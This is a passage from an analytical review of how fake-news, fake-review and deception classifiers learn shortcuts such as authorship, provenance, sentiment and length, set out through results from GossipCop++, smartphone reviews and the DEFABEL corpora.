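The human-written articles come from FakeNewsNet, a public collection with one part about celebrities (GossipCop) and one about politics (PolitiFact). ChatGPT generated the machine-written ones. The enlarged datasets are called GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++.

| Cell | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written real news | 8,168 | 194 |
| Machine-written real news | 4,169 | 132 |
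| Human-written fake news | 4,084 | 97 |
| Machine-written fake news | 4,084 | 97 |

Su, Cardie and Nakov trained on 60% of GossipCop++ and tested on another 20%. They used PolitiFact++ only for testing, as a new domain. The training articles were always half real and half fake. The real half was all human-written, half machine-written or all machine-written, to represent the past, the present and a possible future of journalism. In each setting, they varied the machine-written share of the fake articles, using 0%, 33%, 50%, 67% and 100%.

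They did this with five families of language model (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, ALBERT and DeBERTa), each in a base and a large size, for 150 classifiers in total. They report one accuracy per cell for each classifier, with no spread across repeated runs, so small differences mean little, but most of the differences between mixtures are not small.

### Accuracy in each cell

These are the results for the large RoBERTa on GossipCop++, in per cent. An asterisk marks a cell that was absent from the training data.

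| Real news in training | Machine-written share of fakes | Human, real | Machine, real | Human, fake | Machine, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 0% | 83.71 | 79.93* | 77.85 | 85.43* |
| All human | 33% | 77.34 | 21.54* | 80.42 | 99.63 |
| All human | 100% | 97.55 | 19.83* | 12.12* | 99.76 |
| Half machine | 0% | 75.93 | 97.18 | 79.93 | 20.44* |
| Half machine | 33% | 67.54 | 91.55 | 84.94 | 98.04 |
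| Half machine | 100% | 95.22 | 79.68 | 26.19* | 99.63 |
| All machine | 0% | 29.03* | 94.74 | 92.17 | 4.41* |
| All machine | 33% | 18.06* | 89.35 | 95.47 | 98.04 |
| All machine | 100% | 85.36* | 85.68 | 43.70* | 99.51 |

When RoBERTa was trained on real news that was half machine-written and fake news written entirely by people, it caught 79.93% of human-written fakes but only 20.44% of machine-written ones. Every machine-written article in that training data was real. When machines wrote all the training fakes instead, every human-written training article was real, and RoBERTa caught 99.63% of machine-written fakes but only 26.19% of human-written ones. The kinds of test articles were the same both times, so machine-written fakes do not inherently look real. RoBERTa's predictions depended on which label had gone with machine authorship in training, as one would expect if it used authorship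 as a shortcut.

The other four large models behaved the same way. When trained on real news that was half machine-written and fakes that were all human-written, they caught between 13% and 27% of machine-written fakes. When the training fakes were all machine-written, they caught between 2% and 22% of human-written ones.

When all the real news in the training data was machine-written, RoBERTa caught 4.41% of machine-written fakes if it had trained on none, and 98.04% if they made up a third of the training fakes. In the second case, machine-written articles appeared under both labels, so the classifier could no longer rely on machine authorship alone and had to find another cue. Its accuracy on human-written real news stayed very low, at 18.06%, because the training data still contained no such articles.

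Empty cells in the training data reduced accuracy far more than uneven ones. Across all 15 mixtures, the large RoBERTa's accuracy on GossipCop++ fell below 50% only in cells that were missing from training. When all the real news in training was human-written, the model detected 68.79% of human-written fakes if they made up a third of the training fakes, but only 12.12% if training included none. Someone building a news classifier should therefore check for empty cells before considering exact proportions.

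Larger models didn't reliably do better. After training on human-written news alone, the large RoBERTa caught more human-written fakes than the base version (77.85% against 69.77%), while the large ALBERT caught fewer (59.24% against 67.20%). RoBERTa models were also more likely to label an article fake, while ALBERT models were more likely to label it real.

### Signs that the classifiers learned more than authorship

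Su, Cardie and Nakov argue that the classifiers also learned something about whether articles were true. A classifier that judged machine-written articles only by their source would flag real and fake ones equally often. RoBERTa trained on human-written real news and machine-written fake news came close to calling every machine-written article fake, but it flagged 99.76% of the fake ones and 80.17% of the real ones.

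The classifier trained on human-written real news and machine-written fake news flagged 12.12% of human-written fakes and 2.45% of human-written real articles as fake, so it could tell them apart a little without having seen a human-written fake in training. The classifier trained on machine-written real news and human-written fake news flagged 92.17% of human-written fakes and 70.97% of human-written real articles. But it flagged only 4.41% of machine-written fakes and 5.26% of machine-written real articles, so whatever it had learned besides authorship did not help it tell real from fake in machine-written news.

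Training only on human-written news gives much better evidence, because authorship is then the same for every training article and cannot predict the label. RoBERTa trained this way correctly classified 85.43% of machine-written fakes and 79.93% of machine-written real articles, about as well as it did on human-written news. The other four large models correctly identified 68% to 78% of machine-written fakes and 80% to 89% of machine-written real articles. Su, Cardie and Nakov therefore recommend human-only training when the domain stays the same and the developer doesn't know how much of the incoming news will be machine-written.

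This transfer rules out authorship as the only cue, but it doesn't show that the classifier relied on whether articles were true. ChatGPT based its articles on human-written ones, so the machine-written fakes kept the subjects and often the claims of the originals. A classifier that associated certain celebrities or kinds of rumour with fake news would do well on both versions. Each original and its machine-written version belong on the same side of the split, as do notes about the same patient.

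### How ChatGPT produced the real and fake articles

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to produce fake and real articles in different ways. For each fake article, they gave ChatGPT the title and a short description of a human-written fake, and it made up the rest. For each real article, they had it paraphrase a genuine one. Among machine-written articles, the label therefore coincides perfectly with a second confounder, which is whether ChatGPT composed the text or paraphrased it.

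This is partly visible in the articles' length. The machine-written fakes are the shortest on average, and their lengths vary less than those of human-written news. Su, Cardie and Nakov note in an appendix that length might make it easier to separate real from fake among machine-written articles. In their main discussion, they take the jump from 4.41% to 98.04% as a hint that veracity itself is easier to recognise in machine-written news, but the difference in procedure explains the jump just as well.

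It would also explain why training transferred well in only one direction. After training on machine-written news alone, RoBERTa flagged 99.51% of machine-written fakes and 14.32% of machine-written real articles, a gap of 85 points. On human-written news, the gap was 29 points (43.70% against 14.64%). A classifier that had learned to recognise paraphrases would lose its cue there, since ChatGPT had neither paraphrased nor composed any of those articles. The 80.17% of machine-written real articles that RoBERTa flagged also becomes weaker evidence for veracity, because a paraphrase keeps some of the original wording and may look less machine-written. This problem does not affect the results of human-only training, which used no machine-written text.

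Su, Zhuo and colleagues had earlier trained classifiers on human-written real news and on fake news written by both people and machines, but not on machine-written real news. The large RoBERTa model correctly classified 80.91% of human-written real articles but only 24.24% of ChatGPT's paraphrases of real articles. Two of the researchers had rated 100 pairs of originals and paraphrases from each dataset for readability, credibility and style, and the average ratings of originals and paraphrases differed by no more than 0.1 on a five-point scale. So the classifier was responding to differences that these readers barely noticed. After the team added paraphrased real news to the training data, RoBERTa's accuracy on such articles rose to 90.70%, and the share of human-written fakes it caught rose from 77.97% to 84.46%.

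The second confounder also affects later work on GossipCop++. In *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured the probability a language model assigned to each word of a machine-written article when prompted to turn that article into fake news. Words in fake articles had higher probabilities on average. The difference was statistically significant in 55% of 4,084 pairs of real and fake articles, and in 72% when they used only the sentences that most influenced a classifier's verdict. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a trace of the intent to deceive. They matched the paired articles for length, but text that a model composes freely is likely to be more predictable to a similar model than a paraphrase tied to the names, quotations and details in a human-written article. They found a similar gap in a second, much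 smaller dataset that mixes human and machine writing, so the way the articles were produced may not fully explain the result.

### Mixing sources for a new domain

For a new domain, Su, Cardie and Nakov instead recommend adding machine-written real and fake news to the training data. They base this on how much accuracy dropped from GossipCop++ to PolitiFact++. Most of the drops were smaller when models were trained on equal numbers of articles from all four cells than when they were trained only on human-written articles. The advice does worst on human-written real news. The table compares human-only with mixed training for the large models.

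| Model | Fall, human-only (points) | Fall, mixed (points) | PolitiFact++ accuracy, human-only | PolitiFact++ accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 52.27 | 44.46 | 31.44% | 22.16% |
| BERT | 39.77 | 39.17 | 40.21% | 32.47% |
| ELECTRA | 7.23 | 18.43 | 75.26% | 53.09% |
| ALBERT | 4.67 | 0.04 | 79.90% | 79.38% |
| DeBERTa | 30.24 | 33.68 | 58.25% | 43.30% |

With mixed training, the fall in accuracy from GossipCop++ to PolitiFact++ grew for ELECTRA and DeBERTa. It shrank for RoBERTa, but only because mixed training had already lowered its accuracy on GossipCop++ from 83.71% to 66.63%. RoBERTa also did worse on PolitiFact++, where it recognised 61 of 194 human-written real articles after human-only training and 43 after mixed training. Mixed training did not make any of the five models more accurate on these articles.

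Mixed training did raise every model's average accuracy across the four cells of PolitiFact++, by 3 to 13 points, but nearly all of the gain came from machine-written articles. On human-written news alone, with real and fake weighted equally, the change ranged from a loss of 9.5 points for ALBERT to a gain of 3.6 for RoBERTa. ChatGPT had produced the machine-written articles in both datasets by the same two procedures, so those in PolitiFact++ were new only in subject matter. The advice is reasonable for someone who expects many machine-written articles from a familiar generator, but a service that mostly handles human-written news would wrongly flag more genuine articles if it followed the advice.

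PolitiFact++ is also too small to support many firm conclusions. With 97 articles in a fake-news cell, chance alone can move an accuracy of 60% by about 10 points in either direction. Its human-written real articles are roughly ten times as long as its human-written fake ones, while the two have similar lengths in GossipCop++. Some of the large drops in accuracy on human-written real news may therefore be due to the articles' length rather than their authorship.

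### Urdu news with the same rewriting for both labels

Ali, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu*, avoided the difference in procedure. They had GPT-4o rewrite both the true and the fake items in four existing collections of Urdu news, using the same five instructions in random order. Each original got one rewritten version, so fakes were exactly as common among machine-written items as among human-written ones. As a result, neither authorship nor the instructions given to GPT-4o could predict whether an item was true.

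They then compared a single four-way classifier, which assigned each item to one of the four cells, with a pair of classifiers, one for authorship and one for truth, whose predictions were combined. The pair did better on all four collections, with accuracies of 77%, 87%, 94% and 81% against 75%, 82%, 90% and 68%. A combined prediction is correct only if both parts are right, so the truth classifier must have been at least as accurate as the pair. Fine-tuned models can evidently predict truth well when authorship is no help.

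However, rewriting leaves the other shortcuts in place. In the largest collection, which consists of short items, the fake items averaged 59 words and the true ones 19, excluding very common words. GPT-4o's versions averaged 61 and 20. When Ali and colleagues gave full-length articles to classifiers trained on this collection, the classifiers labeled most of the true articles fake, whether a person or a machine had written them. The researchers suspect that the truth classifier had learned to treat long texts as fake.

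Transfer between the two collections of full-length articles was also poor. Accuracy was 32% in one direction and 48% in the other, compared with about 25% for guessing among four cells. One collection consists of machine translations from English, and in the other, journalists rewrote true Urdu reports with false content. Removing the link with authorship made the test fairer but didn't produce a classifier that recognises false news in general.

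### Changing the wording or tone while keeping the facts

If authorship does harm mainly through its link with the label, rewriting real and fake news in the same way should do less harm. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, tested 17 detectors on original news items and on paraphrases by three language models. On a balanced COVID-19 dataset, BERT's F1 fell from 0.930 to 0.922, 0.902 or 0.877, depending on the paraphrasing model. These losses of 1 to 5 points are much smaller than the swings in the four-cell experiment. A second dataset, LIAR, showed no consistent pattern, but it has six degrees of truth and BERT's F1 on the original items was only 0.232, so the score had little room to fall.

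Das and Dodge noticed that some paraphrases had shifted in sentiment even though an automatic measure rated their meaning as close to the original. Sentiment is itself a plausible shortcut, because fake news often tries to stir up emotion. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the joint distribution of sentiment and label between training and test. For example, most false items might be negative and most true ones positive in training, with the reverse at test. They used 16 datasets and several detectors, including a small classifier trained on the output of a frozen DeBERTa.

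The results varied widely when the researchers only selected existing texts. On GossipCop, reversing the link between label and sentiment raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 47.6% to 57.1%. Reversing the link between label and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 25.6%. Perplexity matters because detectors of machine writing often use it. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only a few dozen articles, so the results for single datasets are rough.

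The effects were much larger when a language model rewrote the texts to strengthen their tone. Averaged over the 16 datasets, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 19.2% when the link with sentiment changed, and to 11.2% in a similar test with generic machine rewriting. Guessing would have given about 50% on balanced data. Detectors trained with the sentiment link also classified sentiment reasonably well, without having been trained for that task.

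Human reviewers judged that the rewritten texts had kept their veracity in 91.2% of cases, so wrong labels cannot explain a drop of 61 points. Rewriting in the supposed voice of a young or old author, or of a man or woman, made little difference, and DeBERTa still scored 74% to 75%. The human reviewers couldn't recognise those traits in the texts. A property that leaves few traces in the text, like the gender of people writing Yelp reviews, is hard for a classifier to use as a shortcut.

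Two language models that Wan and colleagues prompted without training them on the datasets were much steadier. Altering the sentiment lowered their averages from 53.9% to 51.9% and from 58.8% to 52.6%. Their stability is not much of an advantage, because their averages were already low.

These experiments deliberately built a strong link into the training data. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, left the training data unchanged and used a language model to make the real test articles more negative and the fake ones more positive. RoBERTa's F1, averaged over the two labels, fell from 81.33 to 59.82 on PolitiFact and from 74.05 to 57.96 on GossipCop. Ordinary news data therefore already links tone to the label strongly enough to hurt a classifier's performance when the tone changes.

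Part of that drop may be legitimate, though. An expert compared 30 rewritten articles with their originals, ten for each target tone. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but only seven of the ten negative ones did, mostly because the rewriting had altered quotations. The real articles in the RoBERTa test were the ones made negative, so some of them may no longer have been entirely true.

The neutral versions are therefore the better test. Tahmasebi and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1, which they prompted without fine-tuning. The model had correctly flagged 267 fake GossipCop articles, but it classified 128 of them as real when they were rewritten in a neutral tone. Its classification changed for only 26 of the positive versions and 34 of the negative ones. A neutral tone evidently made this model more likely to classify an article as real. However, a Llama that they fine-tuned on neutral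 versions still reached an F1 of 87.76 on neutral PolitiFact articles, so something other than tone must have distinguished the real articles from the fake ones. That could be topic or wording as easily as truth.

### Newer generators and detectors

Most of these results come from tests on fakes written by the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, tested detectors on fakes by a newer model, GPT-5.3 Instant, which changed specific facts in published articles but kept their journalistic tone. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real article as more credible than a randomly chosen fake, which is 50% by chance. DeBERTa detectors with conventional training scored 58% to 59% from the text alone. When also given related news articles retrieved by a search, they scored 59% to 66%.

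Every fake in this experiment was a machine rewrite and every real article was a published original, so a detector could have succeeded by recognising machine authorship. DeBERTa had been trained on fakes from much smaller models, and what it learned about their writing was of little use against GPT-5.3. Its low score shows that it recognised neither machine authorship nor falsehood, but does not measure how well it would separate true from false articles with authorship held constant. The score also suggests that the near-perfect detection of ChatGPT's fakes in GossipCop++ is a poor guide to performance on newer generators. Where the false claim is a changed number or name in an otherwise accurate article, the text may contain almost no sign of it, and a detector needs outside evidence.

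Prompting a stronger model instead of fine-tuning a small one doesn't remove every such bias. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave real GossipCop articles to four leading models of early 2026 and compared how often they wrongly called entertainment news and hard news fake. DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the entertainment articles in the style of hard news changed the verdicts only slightly and inconsistently. In a sample of the errors, the models often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as unreliable in general.

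## Truthful and deceptive writing across datasets

In detecting fake reviews or lies, authenticity means sincerity, which is whether a reviewer gives an honest opinion or someone believes what they are stating. This differs from fake news detection, where the question is whether an article is true. People are poor judges of sincerity. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, cite an average human accuracy of about 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

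People can't reliably identify fake reviews by reading them, so researchers need to know where each review came from. They usually pay crowdworkers to invent fake reviews and take the genuine ones from a website. OpSpam, a widely used dataset from 2011, has 800 fake hotel reviews by paid participants and 800 genuine ones from sites such as TripAdvisor and Yelp. In datasets of this kind, the genuine reviewers have also used the product, while the writers of the fakes have not. A classifier could therefore score well by telling crowdworkers from TripAdvisor users, or people who have stayed in a hotel from people who haven't, without detecting deception.

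Some researchers instead use the outputs of a platform's filter as labels. A classifier trained on these labels learns to reproduce the filter's decisions, which may be wrong.

### Smartphone reviews with the confounders separated

Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, collected reviews so that they could separate the effect of deception from the effects of where a review came from and whether its writer owned the product. They asked smartphone owners on Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, which phone they had liked most and which least, and randomly assigned them to review these phones truthfully or deceptively. A deceptive review had to express the opposite of the owner's opinion. Other participants wrote one positive and one negative review of phones from brands they had never owned. They could look the phones up online but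 couldn't paste text into the form.

To add a second source, the researchers took Amazon reviews marked "verified purchase" and matched them to the Prolific reviews by phone and star rating. The final dataset has 4,168 reviews: 711 truthful and 650 deceptive reviews by owners on Prolific, 723 deceptive reviews by non-owners, and 2,084 reviews from Amazon, which the researchers treated as truthful.

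Their classifier was Extra Trees, a large set of randomised decision trees, rather than a language model. Its inputs were counts of words, word pairs, parts of speech and psychological word categories. To keep out giveaways such as the phrase "verified purchase", the researchers dropped features that didn't vary within a class, which removed 94% of the single words and nearly all word pairs. They trained and tested on positive and negative reviews separately, with equal numbers in both classes.

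Three of the six comparisons each changed one property. The classifier had trouble telling truthful from deceptive reviews by owners, and deceptive reviews by owners from deceptive reviews by non-owners. It was much better at telling truthful Prolific reviews from truthful Amazon reviews. The other three compared truthful with deceptive reviews when one or both confounders coincided with the label. The first row of the table gives the accuracy when only sincerity changed, and the other rows give the accuracy for these three comparisons.

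| Fake reviews | Genuine reviews | What differs | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific owners | Prolific owners | Sincerity | 60.26% | 69.87% |
| Prolific non-owners | Prolific owners | Sincerity, ownership | 66.19% | 74.17% |
| Prolific owners | Amazon | Sincerity, provenance | 86.94% | 84.44% |
| Prolific non-owners | Amazon | All three | 88.12% | 87.78% |

The last row is the usual design for a fake-review dataset. (Its figure for negative reviews comes from the abstract, but the percentages in the main text imply 87.26%.) Provenance accounts for most of the inflation, adding about 27 percentage points for positive reviews and 15 for negative ones, compared with 6 and 4 for ownership. Soldner and colleagues report an overestimation of up to 46%, which is relative to the lower score (88.12 is 46% more than 60.26).

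The words that distinguished the classes show how differences between sources can look like signs of deception. "Smartphone" and "camera" were more common in truthful positive reviews from Prolific than in those from Amazon. When the fake reviews came from Prolific, the same two words were among the strongest signs that a review was fake.

The classifier was also almost equally accurate at separating Prolific reviews from Amazon reviews whether the Prolific reviews were truthful or deceptive. Soldner and colleagues find this slightly counter-intuitive and suggest that some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake. That is possible, since sellers can get around the verified-purchase mark, for example by giving away products in return for praise. But a simpler explanation may be that adding a weak cue to a much stronger one changes few or none of the classifier's decisions, as in the earlier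 example with authorship and authenticity.

These figures all come from classifiers trained and tested on the same kind of comparison, so they measure how much a confounder inflates a score, not how well a classifier transfers. A classifier trained on the usual design might do badly on the controlled reviews, or it might have learned some signs of insincerity along with signs of where a review came from.

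Even the scores for sincerity alone may be too high. Because deceptive reviews had to reverse the owner's opinion, the truthful positive reviews are about phones their owners liked most and the deceptive positive ones about phones their owners liked least. The phone can therefore help predict the label, and the word "iPhone" was more common in truthful positive reviews. Among negative reviews, the truthful ones used more past tense and the deceptive ones more present tense. This difference could come from lying, but it could also arise because people often still own their favourite phone and no longer own their least favourite. This may partly explain why negative reviews were easier to classify.

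Two earlier experiments that Soldner and colleagues describe also suggest that crowdsourced fake reviews poorly represent fake reviews in general. In one, a classifier could tell truthful reviews from deceptive ones, though not very well, when the deceptive writers didn't know the product, but it did no better than chance when they did. In the other, book reviews that crowdworkers had faked differed from fake Amazon reviews that journalists had exposed.

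### Fine-tuned language models on both kinds of reviews

A stronger classifier might find signs of insincerity that word counts miss. Miah and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and two larger language models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), on OpSpam and, separately, on the smartphone reviews. Those reviews were all written by owners on Prolific, so the writers come from the same source and know the product. They also prompted language models to judge the reviews without training or examples.

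| Model | OpSpam | Controlled smartphone reviews |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 88.10% | 73.16% |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 92.25% | 73.40% |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 90.25% | 73.55% |
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 52.35% | 59.76% |
| Gemma 2, prompted | 49.28% | 57.31% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 58.53% | 64.19% |

The fine-tuned models were 15 to 19 points less accurate on the controlled smartphone reviews than on OpSpam. The datasets also differ in subject and size, so this gap alone doesn't prove that provenance is responsible, but the prompted models' results make that explanation more likely. Without labeled examples from either dataset, all three did worse on OpSpam than on the smartphone reviews. If lies about hotels were simply more obvious than lies about phones, the prompted models should have done better on OpSpam. OpSpam was easier only for the models trained on it, which suggests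 that they learned something particular to that dataset. That could include real signs of lying about hotels, but the known difference in provenance is the more obvious explanation.

Miah and colleagues also gave the prompted models ten labeled examples for each review, choosing the ten most similar reviews from the rest of the dataset. When the review was a fake from OpSpam, about seven of the ten were also fakes, compared with about five for fakes in two other deception datasets. Fakes in OpSpam evidently resemble one another. Using similar examples instead of random ones raised GPT-4o's accuracy on OpSpam from 68.40% to 74.50%.

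On the controlled reviews, the three fine-tuned models all scored about 73%, within half a point of one another. Llama and Gemma are more than twenty times the size of RoBERTa, but the extra size evidently helped little. The decision trees scored lower, at 60% to 70%, so there is something in these texts to learn, but it is unclear whether that is insincerity or the choice of phone.

### Opinions, memories and plans

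If different kinds of lies share linguistic features, a classifier trained on some kinds should recognise others. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three English datasets. The first has 2,500 honest and dishonest opinions on topics such as abortion and cannabis. The second has 5,506 stories about events that the writers either remembered or made up. The third has 1,640 statements about real or invented plans for the near future.

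The researchers fine-tuned the two smallest versions of Google's language model FLAN-T5, "small" and "base". Both are tiny by current standards, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still useful. They trained the models on one dataset at a time, on two of the three, and on all three together. When one person had written several opinions, they kept all of them on the same side of the train-test split.

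| Test statements | Model size | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Small | 80.64% | 53.12% | 79.00% |
| Opinions | Base | 82.60% | 49.40% | 82.72% |
| Memories | Small | 76.87% | 55.37% | 75.67% |
| Memories | Base | 80.61% | 54.23% | 79.87% |
| Plans | Small | 71.46% | 55.37% | 69.32% |
| Plans | Base | 71.52% | 55.67% | 72.25% |

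Accuracy fell to between 49% and 56% on the dataset left out of training. Loconte and colleagues call this chance level and conclude that the model found no universal rule for telling truth from lies. But 55% on more than 5,000 stories is too far above 50% to be luck, so some of what the model learned did carry over to the new dataset, though far too little to be useful.

Part of the reason, according to their analysis of the texts, is that several cues pointed in opposite directions in different datasets. Honest opinions were longer than dishonest ones (67 words against 51 on average), and true memories were longer than invented ones (270 against 241), but true plans were shorter than invented ones (47 against 54). Honest opinions had less concrete language and more references to the writer than dishonest ones, while the reverse held for true memories and plans compared with invented ones.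 A classifier that learned from opinions and memories that longer texts are more truthful would be wrong about plans, much as the authorship rule is wrong once the link between author and label has reversed.

The meaning of the label changed too. The opinion dataset contrasts views people hold with views they don't. The memory dataset comes from a study of recollection and imagination, and its "lies" are stories that participants invented on request from a short summary. A model might recognise invented stories but not people arguing for views they reject.

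When trained on all three datasets together, the small model averaged 75.45% and the base model 79.31%. Loconte and colleagues take this as evidence that language models can generalise across contexts. But the test statements came from the same three collections as the training statements, so a model could succeed by learning separate cues for opinions, memories and plans. The base model did almost exactly as well on each dataset as it had after training on that dataset alone. If the datasets shared a common sign of lying, one might have expected training on the other two to help more.

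Truthful and deceptive statements differed consistently in length and complexity among those the base model classified correctly, but among those it misclassified, they hardly differed in any of the 26 features the researchers measured. The model seems to have relied on writing style, so it failed to detect liars who wrote like truthful people.

Also in 2023, Velutharambath and Klinger combined existing deception datasets into a corpus called UNIDECOR and tested RoBERTa within and across the datasets. *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, 2024) describes the result as limited generalisation across domains.

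### Separating what writers believe from what is true

Whether a statement is deceptive depends on whether the writer believes it, not on whether it is true. Someone who thinks the earth is flat and says so isn't lying, but someone who thinks so and argues that it is round, to appear educated, is being deceptive. Most deception datasets contain no record of whether the claims were true, so a classifier might respond to implausible content instead of insincerity.

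In the DEFABEL corpora, an argument counts as deceptive if it contradicts the writer's belief, whether or not it is factually true. For the first corpus, the researchers asked people what they believed about common misconceptions, such as whether camels store water in their humps, and kept the 30 statements on which beliefs differed most. Other participants then wrote a persuasive argument for a given statement, regardless of whether they believed it, and reported their own belief afterwards. This produced 1,031 German texts, 643 of them deceptive.

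In this first design, participants reported their beliefs after arguing for a claim, which may have changed those beliefs. They also argued for only one version of each statement. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) therefore introduces two further corpora, with 968 texts in German and 804 in English. Each participant saw five pairs of opposing statements, picked the statement they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave reasons for it. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. Every writer contributed one truthful and one deceptive text on the same topic, so neither the writer nor the topic predicts the label.

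To see how well classifiers could learn from these texts, the researchers trained them on some topics and tested them on others. They did the same with four older English datasets, including the opinions and plans that Loconte and colleagues used. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the older datasets and English DEFABEL, and a BERT model on the German texts. They also trained simpler classifiers on linguistic features such as length, pronouns and emotional words. The scores are F1 averaged over the two labels, and guessing would score about 0.50.

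| Dataset | Test texts | Best feature-based classifier | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions (also used by Loconte and colleagues) | 500 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Opinions, second dataset | 400 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Single sentences on any topic | 1,434 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Plans | 328 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| DEFABEL, English | 150 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| DEFABEL, German, second version | 192 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The classifiers performed better than chance on every older dataset but roughly at chance on DEFABEL. With 150 or 192 test texts, chance can move an accuracy by 7 or 8 points, so the DEFABEL test results don't rule out a weak signal, but cross-validation on the larger training portions gave no sign of one. The fine-tuned models classified about 48% of the English texts and 46% of the German ones correctly. On the first German corpus, the fine-tuned model in the 2024 experiments labeled nearly every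 text deceptive and so did no better than always choosing the more common label.

The cues that psychologists associate with lying didn't help distinguish deceptive texts from truthful ones. In 2024, Velutharambath and colleagues checked 128 linguistic features of the first corpus and found none that correlated significantly with the label after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, 13 did, about twice as many as expected by chance, but the strongest correlation was below 0.1. In 2025, they found no significant correlation in any of the three corpora.

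The lack of significance partly reflects the size of the corpora. With 804 texts, a correlation has to reach about 0.12 to remain significant after the correction, whereas 0.04 was enough in the dataset of 7,168 single sentences. The confidence intervals are more informative, and for the English DEFABEL texts they are compatible with correlations up to about 0.16. The use of "I" had a correlation of 0.30 with truthfulness in the first opinion dataset, so it works fairly well as a cue for opinions on abortion. In English DEFABEL the correlation is −0.04, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.02, which makes the cue close to useless there.

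Prompted language models had a different problem. They tended to treat factual plausibility as honesty, even though the prompt stated that intention mattered more than accuracy. With a simple version of the prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 12% of the deceptive English texts and 13% of the truthful ones, so its verdicts did not separate the two. Another model, Mistral, was given four essays on camels, two claiming that the humps store fat and two that they store water. Only one writer on each side was sincere. Mistral labeled all four essays truthful and described even one that argued for water as accurate.

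### Whether lying leaves a general trace

Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes in detecting deception probably resulted more from how researchers collected their data than from general signs of deception. They suggest that text alone may contain few such signs, at least when little is at stake. Theories of deception predict that lying takes mental effort and causes discomfort, and that both show in the language. But someone writing a persuasive essay at home has time to plan and nothing to fear. They may use the same techniques whether or not they believe the claim, so "the liar and the debater may be linguistically indistinguishable".

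One objection is that DEFABEL participants were debating rather than lying. They were told to argue a case, and few people would call a barrister or a school debater a liar for doing that. But the older opinion datasets also asked people to argue against their own views, and classifiers did reasonably well on them. Those participants were not told to be persuasive, however, and their topics were moral questions, which they may have cared about more.

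The opinion datasets could also contain a shortcut. If most participants held permissive views on abortion and cannabis, honest texts would mostly be permissive and dishonest ones restrictive, and a classifier could learn to tell permissive texts from restrictive ones, even on a new topic. DEFABEL uses statements on which beliefs were divided, which reduces the risk of such a link. The shortcut would explain the gap in scores without any difference in how people lie, but confirming it would require counting the participants' opinions.

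The opposing view is that a general sign of deception exists and that larger models or better data would reveal it. Loconte and colleagues expected larger models to generalise better, but in their tests the larger size helped mainly on datasets the model had trained on. After training on all three datasets, their base model beat the small one by about four points. On datasets left out of training, it was 0.3 points better in one case and 1.1 and 3.7 points worse in the other two.

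Velutharambath and colleagues later tried GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and neither was substantially better than the smaller models in its family. This evidence is limited because they only prompted the two models, which date from 2024 and are far less capable than current ones. Nobody in these experiments fine-tuned a large model on DEFABEL, and even a capable model might miss a faint signal with only 654 English training texts.

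The case for better data has some support. Besides reviews, Miah and colleagues tested fine-tuned RoBERTa on transcripts of 320 videos in which people described acquaintances. Half of the videos were deceptive, and the model classified 67.92% of the transcripts correctly. Together with the 73% on controlled smartphone reviews, this suggests that lies can leave traces in particular situations even when truthful and deceptive texts have the same provenance, but it doesn't show that the traces are the same from one situation to another.

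Higher stakes might produce stronger signs of deception, but data from real trials can again link the label to a confounder. RoBERTa reached 76.31% on transcripts of 121 clips from such trials. The labels come from the trial outcomes, with statements counted as deceptive after a guilty verdict and truthful after an acquittal or exoneration. Clips from one trial may therefore share a label as well as names, places and events, so they belong together in either the training set or the test set.

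A more direct test of the optimistic view would be to fine-tune a current model on many collections in which truthful and deceptive writers come from the same source, and test it on a collection from a new situation. If accuracy on the new collection rose with the number of training collections, the collections would have to share something. That could still be an artefact of asking people to lie on request, which is how researchers obtained nearly all the lies in these datasets.

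## Human-written and machine-written text across topics and generators

When the task is to detect machine-written text, the label is authorship. A text counts as authentic if a person wrote it, whether or not its claims are true. Topic, length, style and formatting are possible confounders, since each can correlate with human authorship in one collection and with machine authorship in another.

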